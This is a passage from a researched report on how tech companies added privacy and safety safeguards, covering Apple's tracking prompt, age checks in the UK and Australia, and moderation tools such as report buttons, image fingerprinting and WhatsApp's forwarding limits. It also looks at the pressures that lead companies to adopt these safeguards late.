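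More people refused tracking once apps had to ask permission than had used the old opt-out. On 1 April 2021, when refusing meant finding a setting, 21% of adults (weighted by the adverts they saw) had done so. A year later, 46% had blocked all requests, and 64% of the rest refused when an app asked. Many people had evidently been trackable because they had never been asked.

Developers earn more from adverts when advertisers can track users. An advert in the US cost 51% more if the advertiser could track the user, and Kraft and colleagues calculate that Apple's tracking prompt cut the average price by about 21%. Most developers seem to have adapted. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared apps in Apple's store with similar ones in Google's. The number of new apps in Apple's store dropped sharply just after the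 change but recovered within weeks, and the other effects were small. The researchers could not observe developers' profits, so some developers may have stayed in the store and earned less.

The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. Apple uses one box to ask about personalised adverts in its own apps and a different one for other companies' apps. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed one of the two boxes, chosen at random, to each of 11,000 adults in the US and the UK. Consent was 12.4 percentage points lower with the box for other companies' apps. This was a survey, so the answers had no effect on anyone's phone, but the random assignment makes it likely that the boxes caused the difference. In *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, Tsai (2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that the refusal button is at the top of the box for other companies and at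 the bottom of Apple's own.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in February 2025 that Apple might be favouring itself. Apple disagreed but offered changes, which the authority made binding in August 2026. Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning symbol of a hand from the prompt, and give developers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts* that the changes will also apply in some other European countries. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make them, and the commitments last seven years, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. A milder prompt will probably lead more people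 to agree to tracking. Apple could instead have made the prompt for its own adverts just as discouraging, which would also have removed the inequality and would have protected privacy more.

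## Age checks

Google's SafeSearch default for teenagers and Apple's ban on tracking requests to under-18s work only if the company knows a user's age. For about 20 years, most online services either didn't ask new users their age or accepted whatever birthday they typed. Stronger checks became common only when governments began to require them.

### Why COPPA led to a typed birthday

COPPA's duties apply to a general-audience service only when it actually knows that a user is under 13, so a service that never asks for users' ages usually has no duties under the law. If a user enters an age of 11, the service needs a parent's consent to keep collecting the child's data. Getting consent can involve a signed form, a card payment or a check of the parent's identity document. Most social networks avoided this work by banning under-13s. The FTC, which enforces the law, lets general-audience services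 rely on the age a user enters, so the networks had no duty to verify it. A better check would have cost money and turned away users the networks could otherwise legally keep.

Instagram launched in October 2010 but did not ask new users for their date of birth until December 2019, although its terms barred under-13s. COPPA gave it little reason to ask, since it is hard to prove that a company knows a user is 11 if it holds no birthdays. When Instagram began asking, it did not check the answers. It said it wanted to keep out underage users and give young people more suitable settings. No single scandal or law explains the timing, but the UK regulator was then drafting its design code, which expects companies to treat under-18s differently, and they can't do that without some record of age. Instagram began requiring birthdays from existing users in August 2021, days before the code took full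 effect, so the code is a more likely cause of that step than of the 2019 one.

### How the methods work

Many services now do more than ask users to type in their birthday. According to Posos Devrani, Wood studied 70 platforms and found that 46 used at least one form of age assurance. Face-based estimation was the most common method, followed by photo ID and credit cards.

Document matching requires the user to photograph a passport or driving licence and then take a selfie. Software reads the date of birth, checks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photo in the document. It may also use liveness detection, which tests whether a live person or a picture of one is in front of the camera. Document matching is the most exact method because it uses a recorded date of birth, but it excludes people without a document and requires the most sensitive data.

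UK lenders may issue credit cards only to adults, so a service that gets a valid card number can infer that the cardholder is at least 18. But a child can borrow a parent's card, and a card check can't distinguish a 16-year-old from a 15-year-old. Bank checks cover more ages. With the customer's permission, the bank uses its records to tell the service whether the customer is old enough.

Face-based age estimation uses a model trained on photos of people whose ages are known. The user takes a selfie, and the model estimates their age. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need to identify the person. The method is quick and works for people without documents, but every estimate has a margin of error.

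Platforms can also infer age from behaviour. Meta's software scans posts, profile descriptions and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). ChatGPT's age prediction works similarly. Most users never notice such a system, but it has little data to use when an account is new. Ofcom considers it unlikely to support a social media ban at sign-up, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Companies had this technology well before they had to use it for safety. Julie Inman Grant, head of Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, noted in its *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* that many were already estimating users' ages from their behaviour and language.

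A phone or app store can check age once and pass the result to every app. Apple can already send an app the age range associated with a device without sharing a date of birth. Meta wants a single age signal from the operating system or app store, which would also shift much of the work and the blame to Apple and Google. But eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on compliance with Australia's age limit, found that some platforms had not opted into the available signals, even though they had argued for years that app stores should do more. The signal also depends on who set up the device, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet may appear to be an adult.

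### What the margin of error means

Suppose a face-based age estimator is right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within 2.5 years of the true age. With a cut-off at 18, someone who has just turned 16 passes if the estimate is at least two years (0.8 standard deviations) too high, which happens about 21% of the time. With a cut-off at 21, the estimate has to be at least five years (two standard deviations) too high, which happens only about 2% of the time. But the higher cut-off also stops about 66% of adults who have just turned 20.

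A challenge age is a cut-off set above the legal age limit. People who fail the check can usually prove their age another way, such as with a document. This takes a 20-year-old with a passport a few minutes, but one without any document may lose access.

Given published error rates, 2.5 years seems reasonable as an example figure. Those rates are usually average errors, and on a bell curve the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six algorithms in 2024, and the best had an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos. Yoti, a company that sells age estimation, has reported an average error of about 1.3 years for 13- to 17-year-olds. The table applies the same arithmetic to each figure.

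| Source of the error rate | Average error | Standard deviation | 16-year-olds who pass at 18 | 16-year-olds who pass at 21 | 20-year-olds stopped at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoti | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 11% | 0.1% | 73% |
| Example | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 21% | 2% | 66% |
| NIST | 3.1 years | 3.9 years | 30% | 10% | 60% |

NIST's photos covered a wide range of ages, so its figure may be too high for teenagers, and Yoti has a commercial interest in reporting a low figure. In the last column, the most accurate estimator stops the most 20-year-olds because it correctly estimates that they are under 21. Greater accuracy lets a service use a lower cut-off. With Yoti's error rate, a cut-off a little above 19 would pass the same 2% of 16-year-olds as in the example, but stop only about a third of 20-year-olds.

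An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce with face scans. In the example, 34% of children who have just turned 15 would pass a cut-off at 16, and 34% of 17-year-olds would fail it. A higher cut-off would send many more 16- and 17-year-olds, who are less likely than adults to have the necessary documents, to a second check. According to eSafety, an Australian government trial found that face estimation worked well for people far from the age limit. However, it is known to make more errors near 16.

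Repeated attempts make this worse. If attempts were independent, a 15-year-old with a 34% chance of passing each one would have an 88% chance of passing within five. Scans of the same face tend to err in the same direction, so the true figure is lower, but a change in lighting or expression can still alter the result. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is to allow no more than five.

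### UK checks from July 2025

Under the Online Safety Act, services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use a "highly effective" age check, which Ofcom judges by its accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Asking users to type in their birthday doesn't qualify. This duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography, and about six months later for services that host users' posts.

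Users completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). All of the UK's ten most popular pornography sites and most of the top 100 now check ages. Ofcom also found that the direct costs of the checks were not prohibitive. Many pornography sites lost more in advertising income because their traffic fell.

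Some of that traffic went to sites without age checks. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had none, and children could find these services through search engines. A check on one site protects a child less if the next search result has no check. Even so, Ofcom's research suggests that checks deter many children who come across them.

Some of the social media services that children use most still rely on users' behaviour to estimate their age. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and believes they may have missed large numbers of children. Some services that used approved methods had left out liveness detection or a challenge age.

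Ofcom reported that circumvention appeared to be low, while warning that children may not admit to it. Other research found more. The survey for Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* covered 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, and 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass, according to Euronews (2026). The share who said they had bypassed one was 32%, according to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's technology department. Of all the children in the survey,

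- 13% had entered a false date of birth;
- 9% had used someone else's account;
- 8% had used someone else's device;
- 7% had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

These figures add up to more than 32%, so some children had used more than one method. The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a false birthday is not a failure of age assurance technology, because a service that accepts one isn't using any. This defence is reasonable, and it may explain part of the gap with Ofcom's finding, since Ofcom was assessing stronger checks for over-18s. But at least 19% of the children had bypassed a check without typing a false birthday. Among parents, 26% had let their child bypass a check, and 17% had actively helped.

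One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and a face scan then put his age at 15. That estimate would get a child past a minimum age of 13, but not one of 16 or 18. Such stories came from focus groups, so we can't tell from them how common the trick is. The association says credible liveness detection should defeat a drawn moustache, but this is doubtful because the boy was a live person in front of the camera. A challenge age would have been a better defence.

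### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia went further than the UK by setting a minimum age for whole platforms. Since 10 December 2025, the main social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double it, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The rule applies to accounts, so a child may still watch public videos without signing in.

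Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in Australia by mid-December, though the country has only 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, according to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*. The total doesn't show that every child lost access, because many had accounts on several platforms and some accounts were inactive. By early March, platforms had blocked about 310,000 more. Meta's *Our enforcement to date* (2026) reported more than 750,000 removals from Facebook and Instagram up to 30 June. On 6 December 2026, Meta put its total at 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

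Counts of removed accounts leave out the accounts that platforms missed and the new ones that children opened, but surveys can capture both. eSafety surveyed 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February 2026, and in July it published the first results of a two-year study of children and families.

| eSafety survey | Measure | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, January to February 2026 | Child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
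| Under-16s, March 2026 | Child has an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s, March 2026 | Child uses a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The July figures are probably the better guide. eSafety also found in the same study that parents had become less aware of what some children did on social media, particularly girls and 10- to 12-year-olds, so they may have missed some accounts. The follow-up sample was fairly small, at 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). On these figures, about one in five children with an account had given it up or lost it after three months, but only about one in twenty users had stopped using the platforms altogether. The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%.

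An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* also found little early change, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the rule began. Between 15 and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and 9 to 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds. It rose among over-16s, whom the rule does not cover, so use by the younger groups might also have risen without the rule.

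Among parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% put this down at least partly to the platform not having checked the child's age so far. At or near sign-up, most platforms did not use checks stronger than asking for a birth date, so a 13-year-old could still open an account by typing an earlier birth year. When a child entered a birth date that made them under 16, some platforms blocked them for only a few hours. To avoid blocking older teenagers who had entered the wrong age, at least one platform invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check. This also gave 14- and 15-year-olds a chance to pass if a face scan overestimated their age.

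Some platforms also made it hard for parents to report their own children by demanding proof that they were the parents, such as a lawyer's letter. eSafety wants platforms to treat a report as a reason to check the user's age again, and to use a stronger method, such as a bank or document check, if the suspected child has already passed a face scan.

eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026. The communications minister said in October that the commissioner was preparing a case against them, but she had not yet filed one by 20 October, according to Stanciuc. To win, eSafety must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. Evidence that children still have accounts is not enough. The platforms say they are complying.

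### The UK's planned age limit

In June 2026, the UK government decided to bar under-16s from social media from spring 2027, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses. Nine in ten parents who responded backed a ban. The planned default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds will block access between midnight and 6am and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds, although users can change these settings.

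The UK plans to require "highly effective" age checks, which the government presents as a tougher standard than Australia's "reasonable steps". Ofcom approved four methods in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026): photo ID, digital identity services, bank checks and face-based estimation (Telecompaper, *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*). Its list for checks at 18 has seven methods, including credit cards, which are left out at 16 because 16-year-olds can't have them. Photo ID is either the main check or the fallback in all four methods, according to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

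This should close some of the gaps that appeared in Australia, especially if platforms have to check new users at sign-up. It won't stop a parent from helping or a child from borrowing an account. The government has decided not to ban VPNs or restrict them by age. It has asked Ofcom to research how platforms can detect people who use VPNs to avoid checks, and says it may act later if the problem grows.

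### Privacy and free speech

A platform may have to check people over 16 to find users under 16. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many UK adults will therefore have to verify their age. Mysterium VPN, which sells VPNs and so stands to gain from opposition to age checks, objects that the policy builds a system of surveillance while leaving the platforms' business models unchanged.

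An age check can reveal little about a user. A separate company can examine a face scan or document, delete it, and tell the platform only whether the user is old enough. The UK technology secretary also asked Ofcom to make sure that age checks protect privacy. But users have to trust the company to delete the data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals over age checks. A face scan that stores no image would avoid this risk, but people it wrongly rejects may still have to send a document.

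Checks also shut out some people who are old enough. About 94% of UK residents aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, but about 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 have neither, according to VPNLab. They can use bank checks or digital identity services instead, although many may first need to get photo ID.

The free-speech objection is that people who have to identify themselves may decide not to read or post something lawful. In the United States, this argument helped defeat the Child Online Protection Act, whose age checks for pornography sites never took effect. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law, reasoning that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally. The decision leaves open whether states can require age checks for social media, because states may keep pornography from minors but most social media content is speech that minors have a right to see.

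Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has challenged the Australian rule in the country's highest court. A government lawyer told the judges in November 2026 that the ban was a modest, non-partisan and justified curb on political expression. The government therefore does not deny that the rule restricts speech. Under-16s can still read public posts without an account, which supports the claim that the curb is modest, but they can't reply or publish their own.

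Internet Matters was concerned about weak checks, but it also opposed a blanket ban for under-16s. In its response to the UK consultation, Internet Matters (2026) proposed restricting the riskiest features instead, such as livestreaming, location sharing and contact that could harm children. It noted that 83% of children say being online is important for staying in touch with friends and family. The government replied that social media's combination of features creates risks of its own. Limits on single features would let children keep more of what they value, but platforms would still have to check ages to apply them, so the privacy objections would remain.

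## Moderation tools

Moderation tools deal with what people post and send on a service, while age checks control who can use it. Some rely on users to report harm, some compare uploads with known illegal or copyrighted material, and others limit who can broadcast or how far a message can spread. Most of the examples below arrived two to seven years after the product or feature they were meant to make safer.

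### Twitter's report button

Twitter opened to the public in July 2006, and for seven years it had no button for reporting an individual tweet. Users who received a threat had to look for a form in the help centre. In early July 2013 Twitter added a report option to each tweet in its iPhone app and on its mobile site, according to Twitter's *We hear you* (2013).

On 24 July 2013, the Bank of England announced that Jane Austen would appear on the ten-pound note. Twitter users then sent abuse to Caroline Criado-Perez, a journalist who had campaigned for a woman on the banknotes, at a rate of roughly 50 tweets an hour for some 12 hours. Some of them threatened her with rape and murder. Users had to search for instructions on how to report abuse, according to the petition *Add A Report Abuse Button To Tweets*, which had more than 11,000 signatures by 27 July (The Next Web, 2013) and more than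 66,000 a few days later. On 29 July, Twitter promised to bring the button to Android phones and desktop computers. It was available on all platforms by 29 August (Saul, 2013).

The threats led to this extension, which took five weeks, but not to the button itself, which some users already had. Twitter had also faced earlier pressure from Australia's prime minister, Julia Gillard, who called on it that January to do something about bullying, according to iTWire.

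When a user reports a tweet, it enters a queue, where software or a moderator checks it against the rules and can remove it or suspend the account. Users posted more than 400 million tweets a day in 2013. If each moderator could judge one tweet every ten seconds for eight hours, Twitter would have needed about 139,000 moderators a day to read them all. User reports let a much smaller team concentrate on the tweets that users flag.

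Twitter's report button leaves much of the work to the victim. SBS's *Twitter button 'weak response' to rape threats* (2013) reports that Criado-Perez called the button "not progress" because it led to an old form that took too long to fill in. She had received about 600 abusive tweets, so reporting them all at two minutes each would have taken 20 hours. A way to report many tweets at once would have helped her more. Faster reporting can also lengthen the queue of reports to review, and Twitter said in August that it was adding staff to the teams that handle them.

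### Matching uploads with known material

Once moderators have identified an illegal image, software can look for copies without waiting for a report. It turns each uploaded image into a fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. It then compares that fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images.

A simple version of image-matching software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. A resized copy might differ from the original in 3 of the 64 digits, and an unrelated picture in about 32. The software could count two pictures as a match if they differ in 10 digits or fewer.

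If the fingerprint digits of unrelated pictures were random, two pictures would match by chance about once in 100 million comparisons. A service that compared each upload with a million known images would then wrongly flag about one upload in a hundred, so practical systems need more detailed fingerprints than this one.

PhotoDNA applies this method to child abuse images, making it practical to find further copies of an image once someone has identified it. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, and Facebook adopted it in 2011, seven years after launching. No single scandal explains the timing, and the problem was much older. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) describes how Tripod, which hosted free homepages, handled such images in the 1990s. The FBI didn't want Tripod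 to email them, so an employee periodically drove stacks of floppy disks 150 miles to the nearest field office.

YouTube's Content ID does something similar for copyright. Media companies supply reference copies of their works, and YouTube compares the audio and video of each upload with them. When an upload matches, the copyright owner can block it, take its advertising income, or leave it up and track its audience. YouTube launched in 2005 and introduced the system in October 2007, seven months after the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. The lawsuit may have sped up the system's introduction, but it was not the only cause, because YouTube was already working on ways to detect copyrighted material. Copyright owners could threaten YouTube with large damages, which helps explain why it introduced the system only two years after launch.

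A fingerprint can show that a video contains a clip from a film, but not whether the uploader had a right to use it, which a reviewer might be able to judge. Content ID can therefore block lawful videos even when it identifies the clip correctly. This matters much less for child abuse images, because sharing them is illegal in almost any context. Both uses of fingerprinting recognise only material that is already listed, so neither can detect a new abuse image or a crime being filmed live.

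### Live video after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook had no fingerprint for a video that was still being filmed, and the company said nobody had reported the broadcast while it was live. Once Facebook had a copy, it could block identical uploads, but people posted edited and re-filmed versions that were harder to match.

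Facebook opened live video to all its users in 2016. Three years later, in May 2019, two months after the Christchurch attack, it announced that people who broke its most serious rules would lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days, after a first offence. The same week, governments and technology companies launched the Christchurch Call, a plan to stop terrorists from using online platforms.

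The restriction depends on a user's record, so it can't stop someone who has not broken the rules before. A short delay on every broadcast would stop them too, but only if software or a moderator recognised the violence in time. It would also make live video worse for everyone else, because broadcasters could no longer reply to viewers immediately.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. The company therefore can't search the messages on its servers for known hoaxes. It can limit forwarding, though, because the app on each user's phone can enforce the limit.

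WhatsApp launched in 2009 and later let users forward a message to many chats at once, up to 250 according to Gizmodo. In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers spread through the app in India, and mobs killed more than 20 people in two months, according to *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings* (2018). On 3 July the government first asked WhatsApp to act, and the company responded by labelling forwarded messages.

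On 19 July, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test of stricter limits. Fortune (2018) reported that users could forward a message to 20 chats at a time, or five in India, where WhatsApp also removed a quick-forward button beside photos and videos. BOOM's *Government's Second Warning To WhatsApp, Threatens Legal Action* (2018) reported that the Indian government sent a second notice the same day, this time threatening legal action. WhatsApp is unlikely to have designed the limits within hours of this notice, so the killings and the first request are more plausible triggers. WhatsApp extended the limit of five to all users in January 2019.

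Suppose someone forwards a message to as many people as a forwarding cap allows, each recipient does the same, and nobody gets the message twice. With a cap of *k*, the message reaches *k* people in the first step, *k*² in the second and *k*³ in the third.

| Cap | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 62,500 | 15,625,000 | 15,687,750 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 8,420 |
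| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 155 |

Reducing the forwarding cap from 250 to 5 divides the maximum audience by 50 at the first step and by 125,000 at the third. Actual audiences are smaller because most people don't forward everything they receive. If only one recipient in ten forwards the message, and each uses the full allowance, the audience doubles at each step under a cap of 20. Under a cap of 5 it halves, and the message soon stops spreading.

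Groups considerably weakened WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit, because in 2018 each chat could be a group of up to 256 people. One person forwarding a message to five full groups could reach 1,275 others. If each of them forwarded it to five new full groups, it would reach more than 1.6 million people in the second step, and a third step would be enough to cover all 1.5 billion users. People could also forward the same message to another five chats, so the limit added effort but did not cap the total number of chats each person could send it to.

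*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated how messages spread through real networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. It treated a message like an infection that each person could pass on to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups. The lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold in some cases, but a highly contagious message still reached almost everyone. The simulation left out private chats, which carry most of WhatsApp's traffic. A delay can still be useful because it gives fact-checkers more time to respond, and people may lose interest. In the researchers' data, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days.

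In April 2020, after hoaxes about the coronavirus, WhatsApp added a stricter forwarding limit. Once a message has been forwarded more than five times, a user who receives it can send it on to only one chat at a time, according to MacRumors (2020). WhatsApp applies the limit using a hidden counter in each message that goes up with every forward, according to WABetaInfo, a site that follows the app's development. The counter does not record who wrote or sent the message, so it can't provide the traceability the Indian government had asked for.

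The new limit matters most in long chains. Suppose every recipient is a single person and the limit applies from the sixth step. After five steps at the cap of five, a message has reached at most 3,905 people, 3,125 of them in the last step. Each further step adds at most 3,125, for a maximum of 19,530 after ten steps. Without the new limit, the total could reach 12.2 million.

WhatsApp said in April 2020 that the total number of forwards worldwide had fallen by 25% after the forwarding limits of 2018 and 2019. Later that month it reported a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages since the new limit, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures are the company's own, and they measure different things. If highly forwarded messages had made up a tenth of all forwards, a 70% fall in them would have reduced the total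 by only 7%.

The 70% figure may also overstate the limit's effect. WhatsApp introduced the limit after a sharp rise in forwarding at the start of the pandemic, and some of that increase might have faded without it. As NDTV noted, fewer forwards do not necessarily mean less misinformation. Someone who saves a picture and sends it as a new message resets the counter, so the number of highly forwarded messages falls even though the picture is still spreading.

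*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. Among copies of material that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" elsewhere, 59% lacked the label. The researchers also found that users could easily get around the forwarding limits. WhatsApp had begun to address one weakness in spring 2022 by letting people send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, according to WABetaInfo. With groups of 256, this reduces the maximum audience of a single forward from 1,275 people to 259.

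### How moderation became a profession

Reports and disputed matches need people to judge them, but many companies hired specialists only after problems appeared. Tripod's first moderation team was part of customer service. At Craigslist, a classified adverts site founded in 1995, the founder answered most complaints himself and passed the hardest ones to a lawyer, Nicole Wong. Wong later joined Google, which at first had moderation policies only for copyright and child abuse images. The video-calling company Zoom formalised its moderation team in spring 2020, when the pandemic brought it many new users. Members of that team later wrote that such teams are most often formed in a crisis.

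*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) traces the field's development, drawing on Citron's experience advising technology companies and Waldman's study of them from outside. According to a review by Jackson (2025), *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, their history starts with Section 230, which protected companies that moderated but did not specify how they should do it. Companies gradually developed their own rules and procedures, partly by watching their competitors. Pressure from users, journalists, politicians and advertisers led to further changes. By the mid-2010s the largest social media companies had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors. Many of the contractors work for outside firms in poorer countries, where they review hundreds of posts a day, with only seconds for each decision.

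The name "trust and safety" came into use between 1999 and 2010, and the auction site eBay was among the first to adopt it (TSPA, *Introduction to Trust & Safety*). The field got its professional association in 2020. The association's executive director, Charlotte Willner, had built Facebook's first safety operations team (Patja, Douek and Willner, 2022, *The Professionalization of Content Moderation*). The association held its first conference in September 2022 (Hendrix, 2022, *Trust and Safety Comes of Age?*) and now has more than 2,000 members.

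An established team can prepare safeguards before a new feature launches. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, gives the example of an invented social network that is about to add short videos. Its safety staff see the project on an internal list and realise that criminals could use the videos to advertise the sexual exploitation of children. Before the launch they write new guidelines, train reviewers and create a queue for reports. But the chief executive wants to launch before a call with investors, so they don't have time to build a good detection system, and some safeguards are added only after the launch.

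Citron and Waldman argue that the work is shifting from making products safer to documenting compliance with the law, while some companies have cut their teams. Jackson doubts that compliance is to blame for the recent harms and points instead to companies' lack of concern about the consequences. He thinks many of the field's main achievements came from social pressure and the threat of regulation. This fits the case of Twitter, which extended its report button after a petition and public criticism, without a new law.

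### Why companies kept rebuilding the same tools

Trust and safety teams have existed since the late 1990s, but companies seldom pooled what they learned. Stamos and colleagues write that new companies therefore often face problems that others first dealt with decades ago. Companies seldom shared software either. Most companies that host users' posts need a queue for reports, a screen where moderators can review them, and software that detects abuse. Engineers often had to build these from scratch and sometimes moved to other work before finishing, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025).

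Safety software was outside most companies' main expertise, and the large platforms that had built their own kept it private. Few outside suppliers existed, and relying on one was risky. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned posts for other companies, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own system. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, said that Snap, Reddit and others had already built what Discord needed, but only for their own use.

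PhotoDNA was an exception, a tool that companies could share fairly easily because they all wanted to remove the same illegal images. Harassment tools are harder to share, since a joke that one service allows may break another's rules. But companies with different rules can still use the same queue and review screen.

In February 2025 the non-profit ROOST launched with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others to build free, open-source safety tools. It planned software for finding and reporting child abuse images, classifiers for other harms, and consoles with features meant to reduce the strain on moderators. Each company would still write its own rules. Publishing the code could help people evade filters, but it also lets more engineers find and fix mistakes. Security software became widely shared in the 1990s despite the same worry. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among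 ROOST's partners at launch, so some of the companies with the most experience building these tools had not agreed to share theirs through it.

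## What triggers a late safeguard

Safeguards take engineers' time and can reduce how much people use a product, and so how much money it makes. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube together earned nearly $11 billion in advertising from Americans under 18 alone in 2022, according to a Harvard-led study that Wood cites. Companies sometimes add a safeguard without visible outside pressure, as Google did with SafeSearch in 2000. More often, they add one after an event makes leaving the product unchanged bad for business.

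| Trigger | How it acts on a company | Who feels it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scandal | Users protest or leave, and politicians take an interest | Usually one company | WhatsApp's forwarding limits after the killings in India |
| Press coverage | Reporters spread news of a problem or reveal one that outsiders didn't know about | Usually one company | Bing's extra filtering soon after its launch |
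| Lawsuit | A court can award damages or order changes, and the company may settle to avoid the risk | The defendant | Meta's time limits for teenagers in 2026 |
| Legislation | A regulator can fine companies that miss a deadline | Every company the law covers | The end of profile-based adverts for children |
| Business partners | Advertisers can stop spending, payment firms can stop processing cards, and app stores can remove an app | Every company that depends on the partner | Apple's prompt for access to contacts |

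One trigger can lead to another. When a developer found that the app Path was uploading his contacts, technology sites covered the story, and about a week later Apple promised a permission prompt. Apple's rule then applied to every iPhone app, including those that had drawn no complaints. A business partner such as Apple can act much faster than the law because it doesn't need a court or parliament to impose a rule.

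### Public shocks and exceptions

In *Public Platforms*, Ananny and Gillespie define a "public shock" as an incident that draws widespread criticism, raises questions about how a platform works and challenges its owners to behave differently. The incident can happen elsewhere, like a storm, or on the platform, like a video of a beheading. It can also be a news story that reveals how the platform works. The people affected complain, reporters take up the complaint, and the company may apologise or change something. Ananny and Gillespie argue that the change is often only an exception for special circumstances, which leaves normal practice as it was.

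The main example is Uber, the taxi app, which raises fares when demand is high. After Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, Uber's fares reportedly more than doubled in many cases. Users accused the company of exploiting the storm, and news outlets repeated the criticism. On 1 November Uber stopped the increases, promised drivers twice their normal fee and gave up its 20% cut. The offer reportedly cost Uber $100,000 before it ended a day later.

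New York's attorney general investigated Uber's pricing, and in July 2014 the company agreed to cap its fares in emergencies. The cap had to be lower than the prices on the three most expensive days of the previous two months. Uber extended the cap to the whole United States but not to other countries. That December a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and fares there rose to as much as four times normal as people tried to leave the area. After more criticism, Uber removed the increases, offered refunds and later apologised.

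Ananny and Gillespie suspect that Uber chose a cap that would rarely apply. They also point out that a cap for emergencies implies that steep increases are acceptable the rest of the time.

There are several possible reasons why outcries seldom lead to lasting oversight. An outcry usually concerns one platform and one incident, even if other companies do the same thing. It fades once the company responds or reporters move on. Users of a personalised service see only their own version of it, so they can't easily tell how many others have the same problem. An outcry may even release frustration that would otherwise have built support for a law.

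The theory rests on one detailed case and a list of shorter ones, so we can't tell from it how often a shock leads only to an exception. Facebook's News Feed controls of 2006 fit it fairly well, since Facebook removed them three years later. WhatsApp's forwarding limits and Twitter's report button fit badly. WhatsApp kept its limits and later tightened them, and Twitter made the button a permanent feature on every version of the service.

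### Counting changes around a law

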